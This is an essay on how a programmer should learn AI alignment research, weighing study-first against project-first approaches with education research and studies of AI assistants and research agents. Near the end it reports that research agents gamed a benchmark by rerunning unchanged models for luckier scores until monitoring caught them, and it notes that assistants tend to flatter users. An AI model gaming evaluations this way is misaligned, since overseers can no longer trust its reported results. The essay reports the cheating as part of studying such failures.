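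Finally, a larger language model rates the happiness of each output, and she compares the scores with and without steering. For this she needs to understand averages and controls. Suppose steering raises seven outputs by three points each and lowers three by two points each. The average rises by 1.5, even though three of the ten outputs moved the wrong way. For this reason, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also counts the share of samples that move in the wrong direction. As a control, she should also try a random vector of the same length in place of v, because any large disturbance might change the scores.

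| Mistake | What the programmer sees | Can it pass for a result? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over the wrong dimension of the data | Usually an error message when she adds the vector | Rarely |
| Coefficient much too large | Repetition or nonsense | Yes, if she reads only the scores |
| Coefficient much too small | Ordinary text | Yes: "steering doesn't work" |
| First token left in the mean | A weak or strange effect, or no problem at all | Yes |
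| Padding tokens left in the mean | A weaker effect | Yes |
| Happy prompts that share a subject | Cheerful text about that subject | Yes: "I found happiness" |
| No random vector for comparison | Scores that change | Yes |

Only the first mistake normally stops the program. She can catch a coefficient that is too large by reading the text, and a sweep of values usually exposes one that is too small. The others produce a plausible number, so she won't look for a problem unless she suspects one. Experienced researchers make such mistakes too. The inventors of RMU, a method for making models forget dangerous knowledge, thought that it relied on a meaningful steering vector. Later researchers found that a random vector worked equally well, because the method worked by adding something large enough to break the model.

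The exercise therefore supports both kinds of advice. She can learn about attention, padding and controls within days, because each one now affects a number she cares about. But in a project of her own, nobody will have pointed out the two traps in advance, and her results might give her no reason to look up the first token.

### Errors that give no sign

Silent errors are worst in deep reinforcement learning. Achiam (2018), in *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, warns that broken RL code almost always runs without raising an error, but the agent never learns its task. The cause may be a wrong equation or data sent to the wrong place. Code with a serious bug sometimes works in one test environment, so he advises beginners to test in several. Sometimes the only way to find the bug is to read the code knowing exactly what it should do, and a learner gets that knowledge from papers and other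 people's implementations.

Advocates of just-in-time learning reply that a learner will notice when she is out of her depth and can then take a course, but she may not notice. She may have heard that machine learning is an art of adjusting settings until something works, and so spend three weeks adjusting settings. Or her library may, without her knowing, cut every reward above 1 down to 1, so that if she sets a reward of 10 for a small success and 100 for a large one, the program receives 1 for both. She may not even know that standard tools can plot the training for her. A good course covers such details before she needs them.

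The same problem affects judgement. Experienced researchers often have strong convictions about which directions are promising, and beginners can pick up these convictions well before they can tell when they are wrong. Suppose one in ten of the programmer's hunches is true, and her experiments support a true hunch 80 per cent of the time. If her tests are careless and support 30 per cent of the false hunches, then out of 100 hunches they will support 8 true ones and 27 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the supported hunches are true. If better tests support only 5 per cent of the false ones, nearly two thirds are true.

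The figures are invented, but they show why she should practise testing on projects that don't matter. Finding out that an idea she was completely sure of is wrong is useful in a five-day project, but in a six-month one it uses up her savings. Before she tests a hunch, she can spend five minutes listing the ways it could be false. She should be most suspicious of exciting results, since they are more often wrong.

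### Projects that are too hard

OpenAI built Spinning Up in Deep RL, the free course that includes Achiam's essay, partly because people often asked how to start contributing to AI safety. The course also has short implementations, a reading list and exercises. Achiam writes that its intended readers often make the mistake of starting with a system that has too many parts, then lose weeks trying to debug it when it breaks.

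His remedy is a sequence of small projects. Learners first get comfortable with probability, gradients, the common kinds of network and one software library. Then they write the simplest version of the simplest algorithm, which can take only about 80 lines, followed by four harder algorithms of up to about 300 lines each. They test each one on easy tasks, such as balancing a pole, where a run takes under five minutes on an ordinary computer. They move to tasks that take hours or days only when the code works. They repeat every experiment with at least three different random starting points, and preferably ten, because luck alone can make two sets of runs of the same algorithm look like runs of different algorithms.

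Achiam's advice doesn't fit entirely into either camp. He thinks writing implementations is by far the best way to understand the algorithms, but he puts them in an order that a beginner couldn't have worked out alone. Working backward from an interesting problem can't provide that order, because the problem leads directly to the most complicated system.

Some advocates of projects would still have an undecided newcomer try the deep reinforcement learning project first and switch to the course if the project proves too hard. That is reasonable if she sets a date for deciding, perhaps the end of the first week, and has a way to tell whether she is failing. Otherwise she risks spending a month without learning much, and a project far beyond her ability may discourage her from trying another. Mechanistic interpretability is a safer field in which to start with a project because its experiments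 are quick and inexpensive to run. Even there, newcomers do better to avoid papers that require a lot of computing or very technical methods.

### Working without a mentor

Both versions of the just-in-time advice work best with other people. A newcomer who takes one class and then works alone follows only half of the 2024 version. A mentor suggests a question when the beginner can't choose one, knows the earlier work, says when to give up, and looks for flaws that she is too close to the project to notice. Someone who knew about spikes at the first token would have asked about them within minutes of seeing her steering vector. Even one meeting a week can help a surprising amount.

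The programmer can replace some of this. Extending a published paper gives her a question, a method and a number to compare with her own. She can write to a recent paper's first author, who probably has more time than a famous professor, and ask for a short conversation about the work. Another learner can also help. Chan finds it much harder to think of obvious tests for his own ideas than for other people's, and considers good collaborators by far the most useful way to keep his ideas grounded.

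A newcomer without a mentor can't easily replace a mentor's sense of which silent errors are likely. Until she finds one, she is safer with projects that have known answers, though they teach less about exploring.

### When to drop a project

Learners using the sprint method normally abandon their projects. Five hours without learning anything new is a reason to try another approach, and two days is a reason to consider another project. Professionals use similar limits. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a team that explores freely for about two weeks, then looks for an objective task to check whether it has found something true and useful. If it hasn't, the team changes its approach or moves to another problem.

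Schulman thinks that researchers fail more often by switching projects too much than by switching too little. In the middle of a long project, a new idea comes along that looks better mainly because nobody has discovered its difficulties yet. The researcher switches, gets disappointing first results again, and after some months has only half-finished projects. As a rule of thumb, he expects researchers looking back over several months to find many small dead ends, but to have spent most of their time on projects that led to something like a paper or a blog post. For people tempted by new ideas, he suggests setting aside a fixed amount of time for them, such as one day a week, though he hadn't tried this himself.

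Part of the disagreement comes from the work each has in mind. Schulman was developing new learning algorithms, where one wrong detail can hide a good idea and a first success may take months. An interpretability experiment on a small model often gives an answer the same day, so two weeks allow many more tests. A beginner's mini-project has also served its purpose once she stops learning from it, whereas a researcher's project is worth little to other people until it is finished. Chan's month on tree-shaped models illustrates the opposite danger of staying too long, since he continued partly because he felt he had no other ideas.

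The reason for leaving a project matters more than the number of weeks spent on it. Schulman accepts dead ends but objects to leaving a project that hasn't clearly failed because a newer one looks attractive. Sprints carry a similar risk, that people will flit between ideas and never learn to get unstuck. If the programmer can write down what she tested and why it rules out the idea, she should move on. If she can't tell whether the idea or her code failed, she should first try the method on a simple case where it ought to work. If it fails there, she probably has a bug, which is worth a few more days. If it works there but repeatedly fails on the real case, she has better grounds for stopping.

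The balance should also change during her leave. She can drop mini-projects freely, and she can drop the first few sprints unless one produces a result that she tries and fails to refute. After that, Schulman's warning applies. If she spends four weeks on mini-projects and six on three two-week sprints, she has six to eight weeks left for the best of the three. Including its first sprint, that project would get about half of her research time, roughly the minimum under his rule.

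## What experiments on learning say about study before problems

The advisers on both sides argue mostly from their own careers. Educational psychologists have tested part of the question in controlled experiments since the 1980s. In a typical experiment, two groups learn the same material, but only one studies solutions or hears the lesson before attempting problems, and both then take the same test. Although most of the lessons cover school algebra, statistics or science, which are very different from language models, the experiments have a comparison group that the advisers' own careers lack.

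Researchers in this field report their results as effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread:

d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / standard deviation

If the standard deviation on a test is 15 points and group A scores 6 points higher than group B on average, d is 0.4, and the average student in group A does better than about 66 per cent of group B. Some studies report Hedges' g, which corrects d for small samples and is interpreted the same way.

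### Worked examples and working memory

A worked example is a problem shown with its full solution. If the task is to find a in the equation (a + b)/c = d, the example shows a + b = cd and then a = cd − b. John Sweller and Graham Cooper published five experiments on algebra in 1985. The first compared Year 9, Year 11 and university students. The more experienced students were better at recalling equations and at telling apart equations that look alike but need different methods. The other four experiments tested whether worked examples could build this knowledge faster. Some students only solved problems, while others alternated examples with problems of the same kind. The students with examples needed less time, and afterwards they solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. They were no faster or more accurate on problems with a different structure.

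Andy Matuschak's reading notes trace the idea to two earlier lines of research. Studies of chess had suggested that expertise consists largely of stored patterns, and studies of puzzles had suggested that people who struggle with a hard problem often don't learn the general method from it.

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, explain the worked-example effect by the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about. People lose almost all new information from it within about 30 seconds unless they rehearse it. It can hold about seven new items, or perhaps four, and people who must also process the items may manage only two or three. These limits don't apply to information already in long-term memory. Searching for a solution fills working memory and leaves little room for noticing why a step worked, so a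 person can find the answer and still learn almost nothing.

The programmer would meet this problem if she tried to write attention from a blank file in her first week. She would have to keep track of the three dimensions of the data, the order of the matrix multiplications, the step that hides later tokens, and the reason for dividing the scores by a constant. She wouldn't have to think about the Python loops, because she writes them every day, but the other four items are all new to her and exceed the limit of two or three. With a commented implementation beside her, she could deal with them one at a time.

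Sweller and Cooper's students solved a problem after each example, so study and practice alternated within minutes. Their result therefore doesn't justify a month of reading before the first exercise. Many programmers still find the result hard to accept. A post in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, calls this research unintuitive because it seems obvious that people learn to program by programming. The writer accepts the evidence against common practice but sees few obvious answers in it about how to teach computing better.

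### The debate over guidance

Kirschner and colleagues extended the argument from worked examples to whole methods of teaching, including discovery learning, inquiry learning and problem-based learning, in which students start from a realistic problem and look for the knowledge they need. They considered one experiment especially important. Klahr and Nigam (2004) compared two ways for children to learn to design a fair experiment by changing one factor at a time. Children who received direct instruction, with explanations and examples, learned far more than those who explored for themselves. The few who discovered the method on their own showed no sign of understanding it better than those who had been taught it.

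Kirschner and colleagues also distinguish learning a discipline from practising it. Researchers can investigate freely because they already know a lot about their field, so a beginner who copies their way of working may not learn what they know. This objection applies to learning through projects in general, but less strongly to a mini-project that reproduces a published result, because the beginner can follow the paper.

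Learners' preferences may be a poor guide to how well a course teaches them. In research that Kirschner and colleagues describe, less able learners who chose the less guided version of a course tended to enjoy it, even though they learned less. A review of about 70 studies found several experiments in which such students scored lower after a loosely guided course than they had before it. The programmer should therefore be careful about taking her enjoyment of a project as evidence that she is learning.

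Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn (2007), in *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning*, replied that Kirschner and colleagues had confused guided methods with unguided ones. They agreed that there is little evidence for leaving learners to explore alone. But in problem-based and inquiry classes, teachers ask questions, break up the task, show how an expert would reason, and give short lectures once students see why they need them. Hmelo-Silver and colleagues call these lectures just-in-time instruction. Unlike the alignment advisers' just-in-time learning, this instruction relies on a teacher to decide when the learner needs the lesson.

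The largest study that Hmelo-Silver and colleagues cite, by Geier and colleagues, compared 1,803 middle-school students in a large American city with 17,562 students in other schools in the same district. The first group took up to three inquiry units, each lasting six to nine weeks. They scored higher on the state science exam, with effect sizes of 0.44 in the first cohort and 0.37 in the larger second one, and the gains were still visible up to a year and a half later. The participating schools may have differed from the others in more than their science lessons. Hmelo-Silver and colleagues concede that controlled experiments on these methods are scarce, and that students in most studies of problem-based learning had chosen the method themselves.

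Evidence from medical schools covers years of study rather than hours. About 60 schools in North America had adopted problem-based learning by 2006. Two meta-analyses from 1993 (a meta-analysis combines the results of many studies) found that students taught this way did somewhat worse on tests of basic science and better in clinical work. One also found that they studied longer each day and ordered more unnecessary tests for their patients. A third review from the same year found no difference in problem solving. A 2003 meta-analysis found no effect on tests of factual knowledge and a moderate advantage in applying knowledge. Part of the clinical advantage may come from more hours in clinics. That would still matter to a newcomer, because the project-first advisers want her to get hours of research practice.

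In a 2007 reply to their critics, Sweller, Kirschner and Clark pointed out that one group, Schmidt and colleagues, accepted the importance of guidance and denied only that problem-based learning lacked it. By then the two sides were arguing mainly about how complete the guidance should be and when it should come. Neither side recommended picking an interesting problem and working on it with nobody to ask when stuck, as many self-taught newcomers do. A newcomer who follows written instructions for making a steering vector has some guidance, but she has much less when she looks for a direction of her own.

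### When help becomes a hindrance

The benefit of worked examples shrinks as learners gain experience and eventually reverses. Kalyuga and colleagues called this the expertise reversal effect. *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a summary of one of their papers, gives the usual explanation. An experienced learner already has a pattern for the task in long-term memory. If the instructions explain the same pattern again, she still has to read them and match them to what she knows, which takes up working memory she could have used on the problem.

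Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod's 2025 meta-analysis of the effect covered 60 studies, 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* gives the main figures. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with strong support than with weak support, by 0.505 standard deviations, so the average novice with strong support outscored about 69 per cent of novices with weak support. Learners with a lot of prior knowledge did better with weak support, by 0.428 standard deviations, so the average advanced learner with weak support outscored about two thirds of those with strong support. The effect was strongest in higher education, the level nearest to the programmer's, and weaker in languages and the humanities.

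These figures share a weakness. Rey and Fischer (2013) pointed out in *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* that nobody had yet tested the effect by teaching the expertise to a randomly chosen group. Researchers had compared people who already knew different amounts. Those who knew more may also have been more confident or more interested in the subject, and either could help them learn without much support.

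The studies also don't establish when someone stops being a novice, because both knowledge and support are matters of degree. Learning and the Brain suggests that teachers start a unit with questions. Students who can't define the basic terms are novices, and students who combine ideas in ways the class hasn't discussed are well past that stage. The programmer can question herself in the same way, and should do so for each topic. She is an expert in Python and a novice in deep learning, so a good tutorial for her would explain every line of the attention calculation but not the loops. A tutorial for complete beginners would waste her time on the loops, and she would get lost in the attention calculation if she started with a research codebase.

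The case for studying the foundations first also assumes that earlier knowledge speeds up later learning. A meta-analysis of 8,776 effect sizes gives this assumption mixed support. What students knew before a course correlated strongly with what they knew after it (0.53), but had almost no correlation with how much of the remaining material they learned (−0.06), though individual results for the latter ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. So people who start ahead usually stay ahead, but general preparation doesn't reliably make them learn faster. What they already know probably matters a great deal. Understanding vectors should help someone learn attention, but it is harder to see how a proof about the Hessian would.

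### Attempting the problem before the lesson

Manu Kapur developed productive failure, which reverses the usual order of a lesson. Students first try several approaches, often in groups, to a problem whose solution they haven't learned. Most of them fail. The teacher then explains the correct method and compares it with what they tried. Many of the lessons teach variance. For example, students might invent ways to measure which of three football players scores most consistently before they learn any formula. When researchers gave the same kind of problem to students who had already had the lesson, they applied the formula and got the right answer without exploring.

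According to Kapur, a failed attempt prepares a learner for the lesson because she recalls the relevant things she knows, finds out what she is missing, and then listens for it. An experiment by Schwartz and Bransford (1998), which Hmelo-Silver and colleagues describe, fits this account. Students who tried to explain patterns in data from real memory experiments before hearing a lecture on memory learned much more from the lecture than students who heard it without working on the data first.

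A 2021 meta-analysis, which Kapur co-wrote, combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies of whether students learn more by trying problems before or after instruction. Students who began with problems scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on tests of conceptual knowledge and transfer to new problems (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), so the average student among them would outscore about 64 per cent of those who had the lesson first. On tests of procedures, such as carrying out a calculation, the order made almost no difference (−0.03, from 51 comparisons).

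The advantage of starting with problems also varied with the learners, the subject and the lesson. Among children in the second to fifth grades, the results slightly favoured starting with instruction. The advantage grew when students worked in groups, produced several solutions, and had a teacher who built the lesson on those solutions. Someone alone with a textbook has none of these features, but she can imitate the last by writing down her own approach before she reads the solution and then working out why the two differ.

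The 0.36 may be an upper estimate. The search covered only articles that cited one of five papers on productive failure, so it may have missed studies by people outside this line of research. In 85 of the 166 comparisons, whole classes took part without random assignment, sometimes with different teachers. These comparisons followed the design principles of productive failure much more closely than the randomised ones did, with average fidelity scores of 77 and 32 per cent. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the larger effect in faithful versions comes from the method and how much from the looser comparison. The meta-analysis also reports 0.87 after adjusting for publication bias, but that adjustment uses only the statistically significant results, and when effects vary between studies, it tends to reflect the successful ones.

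One field result is weaker evidence still, because the students chose whether to take part. *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), a news item from the university ETH Zurich, describes a course in which students could attempt extra problems before five key lectures each semester. About 60 per cent did so, and their success rate was 20 per cent higher than the usual 55 per cent. But if 55 of 100 students would pass in any case, and 40 of those 55 were among the 60 volunteers, two thirds of the volunteers would pass even if the extra problems taught them nothing.

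In a randomised study of adults, Capon and Kuhn (2004) had MBA students learn one concept through problem-based learning and another through a lecture, and varied which concept went with which method. The students remembered the facts equally well with both methods, but they wrote essays that connected ideas better about the concept they had learned through problems.

The results on general scientific skills, such as changing one variable at a time in Klahr and Nigam's study, are the most relevant to research, and they slightly favour instruction first. Algebra students can often see that their answer is wrong, but a badly designed experiment still gives a result, so students may not notice the flaw. Without instruction, they may also try to produce a particular outcome instead of finding out whether a factor matters. The programmer can easily do this with her steering vector by adjusting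 the coefficient until the text sounds happy and then stopping. The happy text would not prompt her to try a random vector as a control. She would do better to learn about controls before the exercise, even if she leaves the theory of attention until later.

### Forgetting what isn't used

People who study a topic long before they need it also lose part of it. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 data points from 53 articles on trained skills that people then stopped using. There was no loss immediately after training (−0.01), but after more than a year without practice the loss was about 1.4 standard deviations, which put the average person near the 8th percentile of a newly trained group. People lost more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demanded accuracy than on those that demanded speed, and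 debugging a training run is a mental task that demands accuracy.

A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), includes 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It criticises the earlier reviews for relying on few studies, most of them with short gaps between training and test. It also finds that the way researchers measure decay can bias their conclusions, especially when people relearn a skill. It covers skills with a physical component, so it doesn't give a better figure for mathematics or programming. The loss is probably large, but 1.4 is only a rough estimate of it.

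The programmer will forget some topics much more than others. She will use linear algebra every day once she starts experiments, so she has little time to forget it. Reinforcement learning took 36 hours in the learner's log of Hilton's curriculum. If she then works on interpretability for a year, she may lose much of her ability to write reinforcement learning code by the time she needs it. She will probably still remember that reinforcement learning exists and roughly what it does, which is what Wentworth wants from a first encounter with a subject. Forgetting is therefore a reason not to study topics thoroughly if she won't use them soon, but a much weaker reason not to survey them quickly.

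### How the results apply to the programmer

The three bodies of research on teaching conflict less than the debate suggests, because their experiments compare different things. Most worked-example studies compare a group that sees solutions with a group that gets little explanation, whereas the productive-failure studies give both groups the explanation and change only whether it comes before or after the problem. So a learner can try a problem first without losing anything, provided that she knows enough to make a real attempt and a good explanation follows soon.

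In her first weeks with neural networks, the programmer has no such knowledge. She should read a short piece of commented code, close it, write her own version and compare them, then repeat with the next piece. After a few weeks she can try problems before studying. She might attempt the steering vector without reading about the first token, write down anything odd in the numbers, and look for the explanation the same afternoon. If she waits a month, the failed attempt will no longer be fresh in her mind, and the explanation will probably help her less. She can leave topics that her projects don't use until later.

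None of the studies shows how many weeks a newcomer should spend on the first stage. Many of the interventions lasted less than a day. About three quarters of the comparisons in the 2021 meta-analysis concerned mathematics or physics, and few of the learners were postgraduates or professionals. The learners didn't choose the topic or decide when the lesson ended, and a teacher was usually present. The tests, often given within days, had questions with known answers. They can't measure whether a person picks a useful question, notices a suspicious result or gives up an idea at the right time.

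| Advice | Closest evidence | How well it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Code a small transformer during the first month | Worked examples help novices when they alternate with problems | Fairly well, if she begins with commented code |
| Learn a topic when a project calls for it | Problems before instruction; loss of unused skills | Fairly well for concepts, if a good explanation follows soon; poorly for experimental method |
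| Move on to mini-projects after a month, ready or not | Support that helps novices hinders advanced learners | Supports the direction, not the date |
| Finish the mathematics before any deep learning | Prior knowledge predicts later scores but not gains | Weakly, and only for mathematics that the next topic uses |
| Survey many fields to learn what tools exist | Loss of unused skills | Hardly at all, since the studies measured performance and not recognition |
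| Leave research taste for later; drop most early projects | None | Not at all |

In the second half of her leave, the advice in the last row matters most. Kirschner and colleagues would probably say that judgement also depends on a large store of knowledge, and their chess evidence makes that plausible. But a chess player learns the result of each game within hours, while a researcher may wait months to find out whether a question was worth asking, so it is unclear how far the comparison holds.

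## How AI assistants change what must be learned first

In the classroom experiments, learners got help from a teacher, a textbook or each other. The programmer can also ask an AI assistant whenever she likes. It can explain material, write the code for her experiments, or carry out a whole piece of research on its own. Each of these uses substitutes for a different part of the foundations.

### Explaining material

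A learner who met an unfamiliar symbol in a paper used to have to find the textbook chapter that explained it. Now she can paste a screenshot into a chat window and ask what the symbol means. This weakens one argument for studying topics in order, that a textbook introduces each idea before the reader needs it. An assistant can explain a missing idea when she runs into it, in the notation of the paper she is reading.

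The one-month plan relies on AI assistants. They often outperform novices but struggle to outperform experts, so they are especially useful in a field that is new to the learner. They answer much better if a newcomer includes the paper or the library's source code with her question. She can also put the same question to two models and compare the answers, or ask for exercises, such as a Python file of empty functions with tests that check her solutions. Tests like these would have helped the learner who worked through Hilton's curriculum and often couldn't tell whether an answer was right.

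Assistants also tend to agree with whoever is asking. If the programmer asks for comments on her explanation of activation patching, she may get praise even if it is muddled. The plan therefore has her present it as somebody else's claim that seems wrong to her, and ask for help giving that person direct but constructive criticism. Then she revises and asks again. This framing can also lead an assistant to find faults in a correct explanation, so she still has to judge the objections, preferably by running code.

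Explanations of this kind probably help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They randomly chose who could use AI, then tested everyone without it. Students without access averaged 56.3 per cent, and those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher, an effect of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later the difference was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations.

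Most of the students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain concepts, and their gains lasted. The 9 per cent who had it do the work for them handed in better essays that day, but the advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote without AI. That group probably had fewer than ten people, and they chose to delegate, so they may have been less interested in learning from the start.

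*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a group of trials with 1,222 participants in all. AI assistance improved people's performance while they had it but lowered their performance afterwards (d of about −0.42). The decline occurred mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

Designers can build that distinction into a tool. In the trial reported in *AI Cosmos* (2026), 54 learners practised programming problems with an unrestricted assistant, an assistant acting as a teacher, or a guided workbench where they wrote, ran and debugged code. The workbench group gained the most, among both weaker and stronger starters. However, the workbench's developers ran the trial, and no group had more than 19 people.

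An assistant can therefore do much of the looking-up that people used to need a course for. The programmer still needs to know what to ask. An assistant can probably explain the first token's unusual length within a minute, but only if she has printed the lengths and noticed it. This makes Wentworth's quick first pass over many subjects more useful, and memorising their details less useful.

### Writing experiment code

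Two anecdotes favour starting research sooner. In September 2025 an interpretability mentor wrote that his trainees of six months earlier had been strikingly better than those of a year earlier, and he attributed a good part of the difference to better language models. The second anecdote, from the 2024 advice on empirical research, is about a trainee who had not studied computer science but entered MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment research, in 2023 with good views on AI risk. The trainee had GPT-4 write most of the code and did very well.

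Neither story has a comparison group. The mentor may have picked stronger trainees the second time, or taught them better. A trainee who delegated the code and produced nothing probably wouldn't appear in anyone's advice. Still, the second story shows that one person with a mentor succeeded while delegating the code to a much weaker model than today's. That counts against the older view that newcomers need strong coding skill before anything else.

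The evidence for caution is better. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience, so they resemble the programmer more than school pupils do. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, they knew to expect the quiz.

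Participants who used an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz and the others 67, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The research paper also gives the gap as 17 per cent, but the difference it reports, 4.15 points out of 27, is closer to 15. The effect size was 0.738, so the average assisted participant scored lower than about 77 per cent of the unassisted ones. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions.

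The gap was widest on debugging. Unassisted participants ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the assisted group, and some of those errors required them to work out how Trio behaves. Scores in the assisted group depended heavily on how people used the assistant.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
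| Asked questions on the first task, then handed over the second | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny and people sorted themselves into them, so the table can't show that the last method is the best. The results do fit the research on worked examples, since generated code serves as a worked example when a learner reads and questions it, but not when she pastes and forgets it. Typing out the generated code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference.

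In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page, using either a coding agent, which edits the user's files directly, or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished this first task faster and more accurately, but scored far lower on questions about their own code (d above 0.80). They did slightly better at extending the program without the agent, but worse once the researchers controlled for the better code they had started from.

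Students who pasted the task description as a prompt, or accepted every edit automatically, tended to understand least. Students who already knew web programming understood their code better in both groups, but among agent users that knowledge made no difference to how well the first task turned out. A working program used to be decent evidence that its author had learned something. With an agent writing the code, a programmer can finish a mini-project in an afternoon, and the fact that it runs is no longer evidence that they learned anything.

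Differences between the studies may explain why Contractor and Reyes found gains while Shen and Tamkin found losses. In Contractor and Reyes's study, both groups spent the same amount of time learning, and the students' payment depended on their performance. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to finish as fast as possible. Learning facts about carbon capture also differs from learning to debug, which people do largely by getting stuck. Like the undergraduates, the programmer has a reason to learn, but much of what she wants to learn is closer to Trio than to carbon capture. Other studies suggest that her risk is common. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) cites a review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming education, about two thirds of which reported superficial learning from over-reliance, though that count doesn't measure how large the losses were.

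AI assistants remove most of the need to remember a library's commands, write plotting code or set up a rented GPU for experiments. The code can still contain silent errors, such as including padding tokens when averaging activations to compute a steering vector. The assistant may avoid these errors unasked, but a newcomer can tell whether it did only by reading the code with them in mind.

Faster coding also makes careless testing more harmful. Suppose, as before, that one idea in ten works and that her tests support 30 per cent of the false ones. If an assistant lets the programmer try 20 ideas in four weeks instead of ten, she is more likely to find one that works, but she will also end up with about five false findings instead of about three. To guard against them, she needs to know what starting loss to expect and how to calculate the standard error of a difference, and she needs to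 be in the habit of running a random vector as a control.

A newcomer can reasonably write attention and her first steering vector herself, using the assistant only for explanations, and let it do the plotting and file handling from the first day. Once she has written a piece of code correctly, she loses little by delegating that kind of code.

### Carrying out research

Agents can now also run a project from question to written paper. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the main questions of two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tables can handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and rented GPUs. The original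 researchers then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both of their papers clearly failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers thought the first hypotheses were sensible and much like their own early ones, but the agents dropped them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other abandoned six approaches within fourteen hours and concluded that no good detector of that kind could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

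Repeated feedback from AI reviewers didn't fix the agents' drafts, though it raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The reviews mixed serious flaws with many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A newcomer can learn from an AI review about problems she has never heard of, which partly answers the worry that just-in-time learners don't know what they are missing. But she still has to judge which objections are serious enough to invalidate the result.

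Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had their own preferred answers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI research will soon accelerate on its own. When they repeated one of the two projects with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different tools, they found much the same failures. They plan further runs with newer models, so the finding could soon be out of date.

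Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, obtained a much better result on a different kind of task. Their agents tried to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each one in about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and shared the results. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

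closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.6 out of 1 and the trained one 0.7, the method has closed a quarter of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But two of the runs on flattery closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

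Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for the same benchmarks. On all seven failures the researchers attempted, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Starting an agent from a human idea didn't help.

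The agents' best score is also the highest of roughly 150, so it is biased upward. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it was. Some agents tried to exploit this by rerunning an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Monitoring caught 39 cheating methods out of 1,601, and 26 of them were reruns of this kind. Someone who has never thought about random error would take every rise in the top score as progress.

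The two studies differ mainly in whether a number could measure the agents' success. Chen and colleagues supplied good measures before the agents began, and when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise. Kirgis and colleagues left the agents to decide what would count as evidence, and much alignment work requires the same kind of judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents on such tasks could produce persuasive results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. This is an argument rather than a finding, but the two rejected papers show how an honest agent can reach an unsupported conclusion.

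Agents make it less valuable for a newcomer to be able to try many training recipes against a fixed benchmark. They make it more valuable to be able to build the benchmark, check that it measures what it is supposed to measure, and recognise when a negative result comes from a weak test. These skills require statistics, practical knowledge of how models behave, and research taste. Agents shorten experiments, but they may not shorten the time it takes to learn whether a question was worth asking.

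### Adding to AI research or multiplying it

How much deeper knowledge is worth depends on how human and AI work combine. The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two simple possibilities. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, people do some of it and AI systems do the rest. In the multiplicative model, people increasingly direct and judge the work of AI systems, as a supervisor does with graduate students, so the output depends on how well the people understand the subject. If H is the human contribution and A the AI contribution, total research R is

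additive: R = H + A

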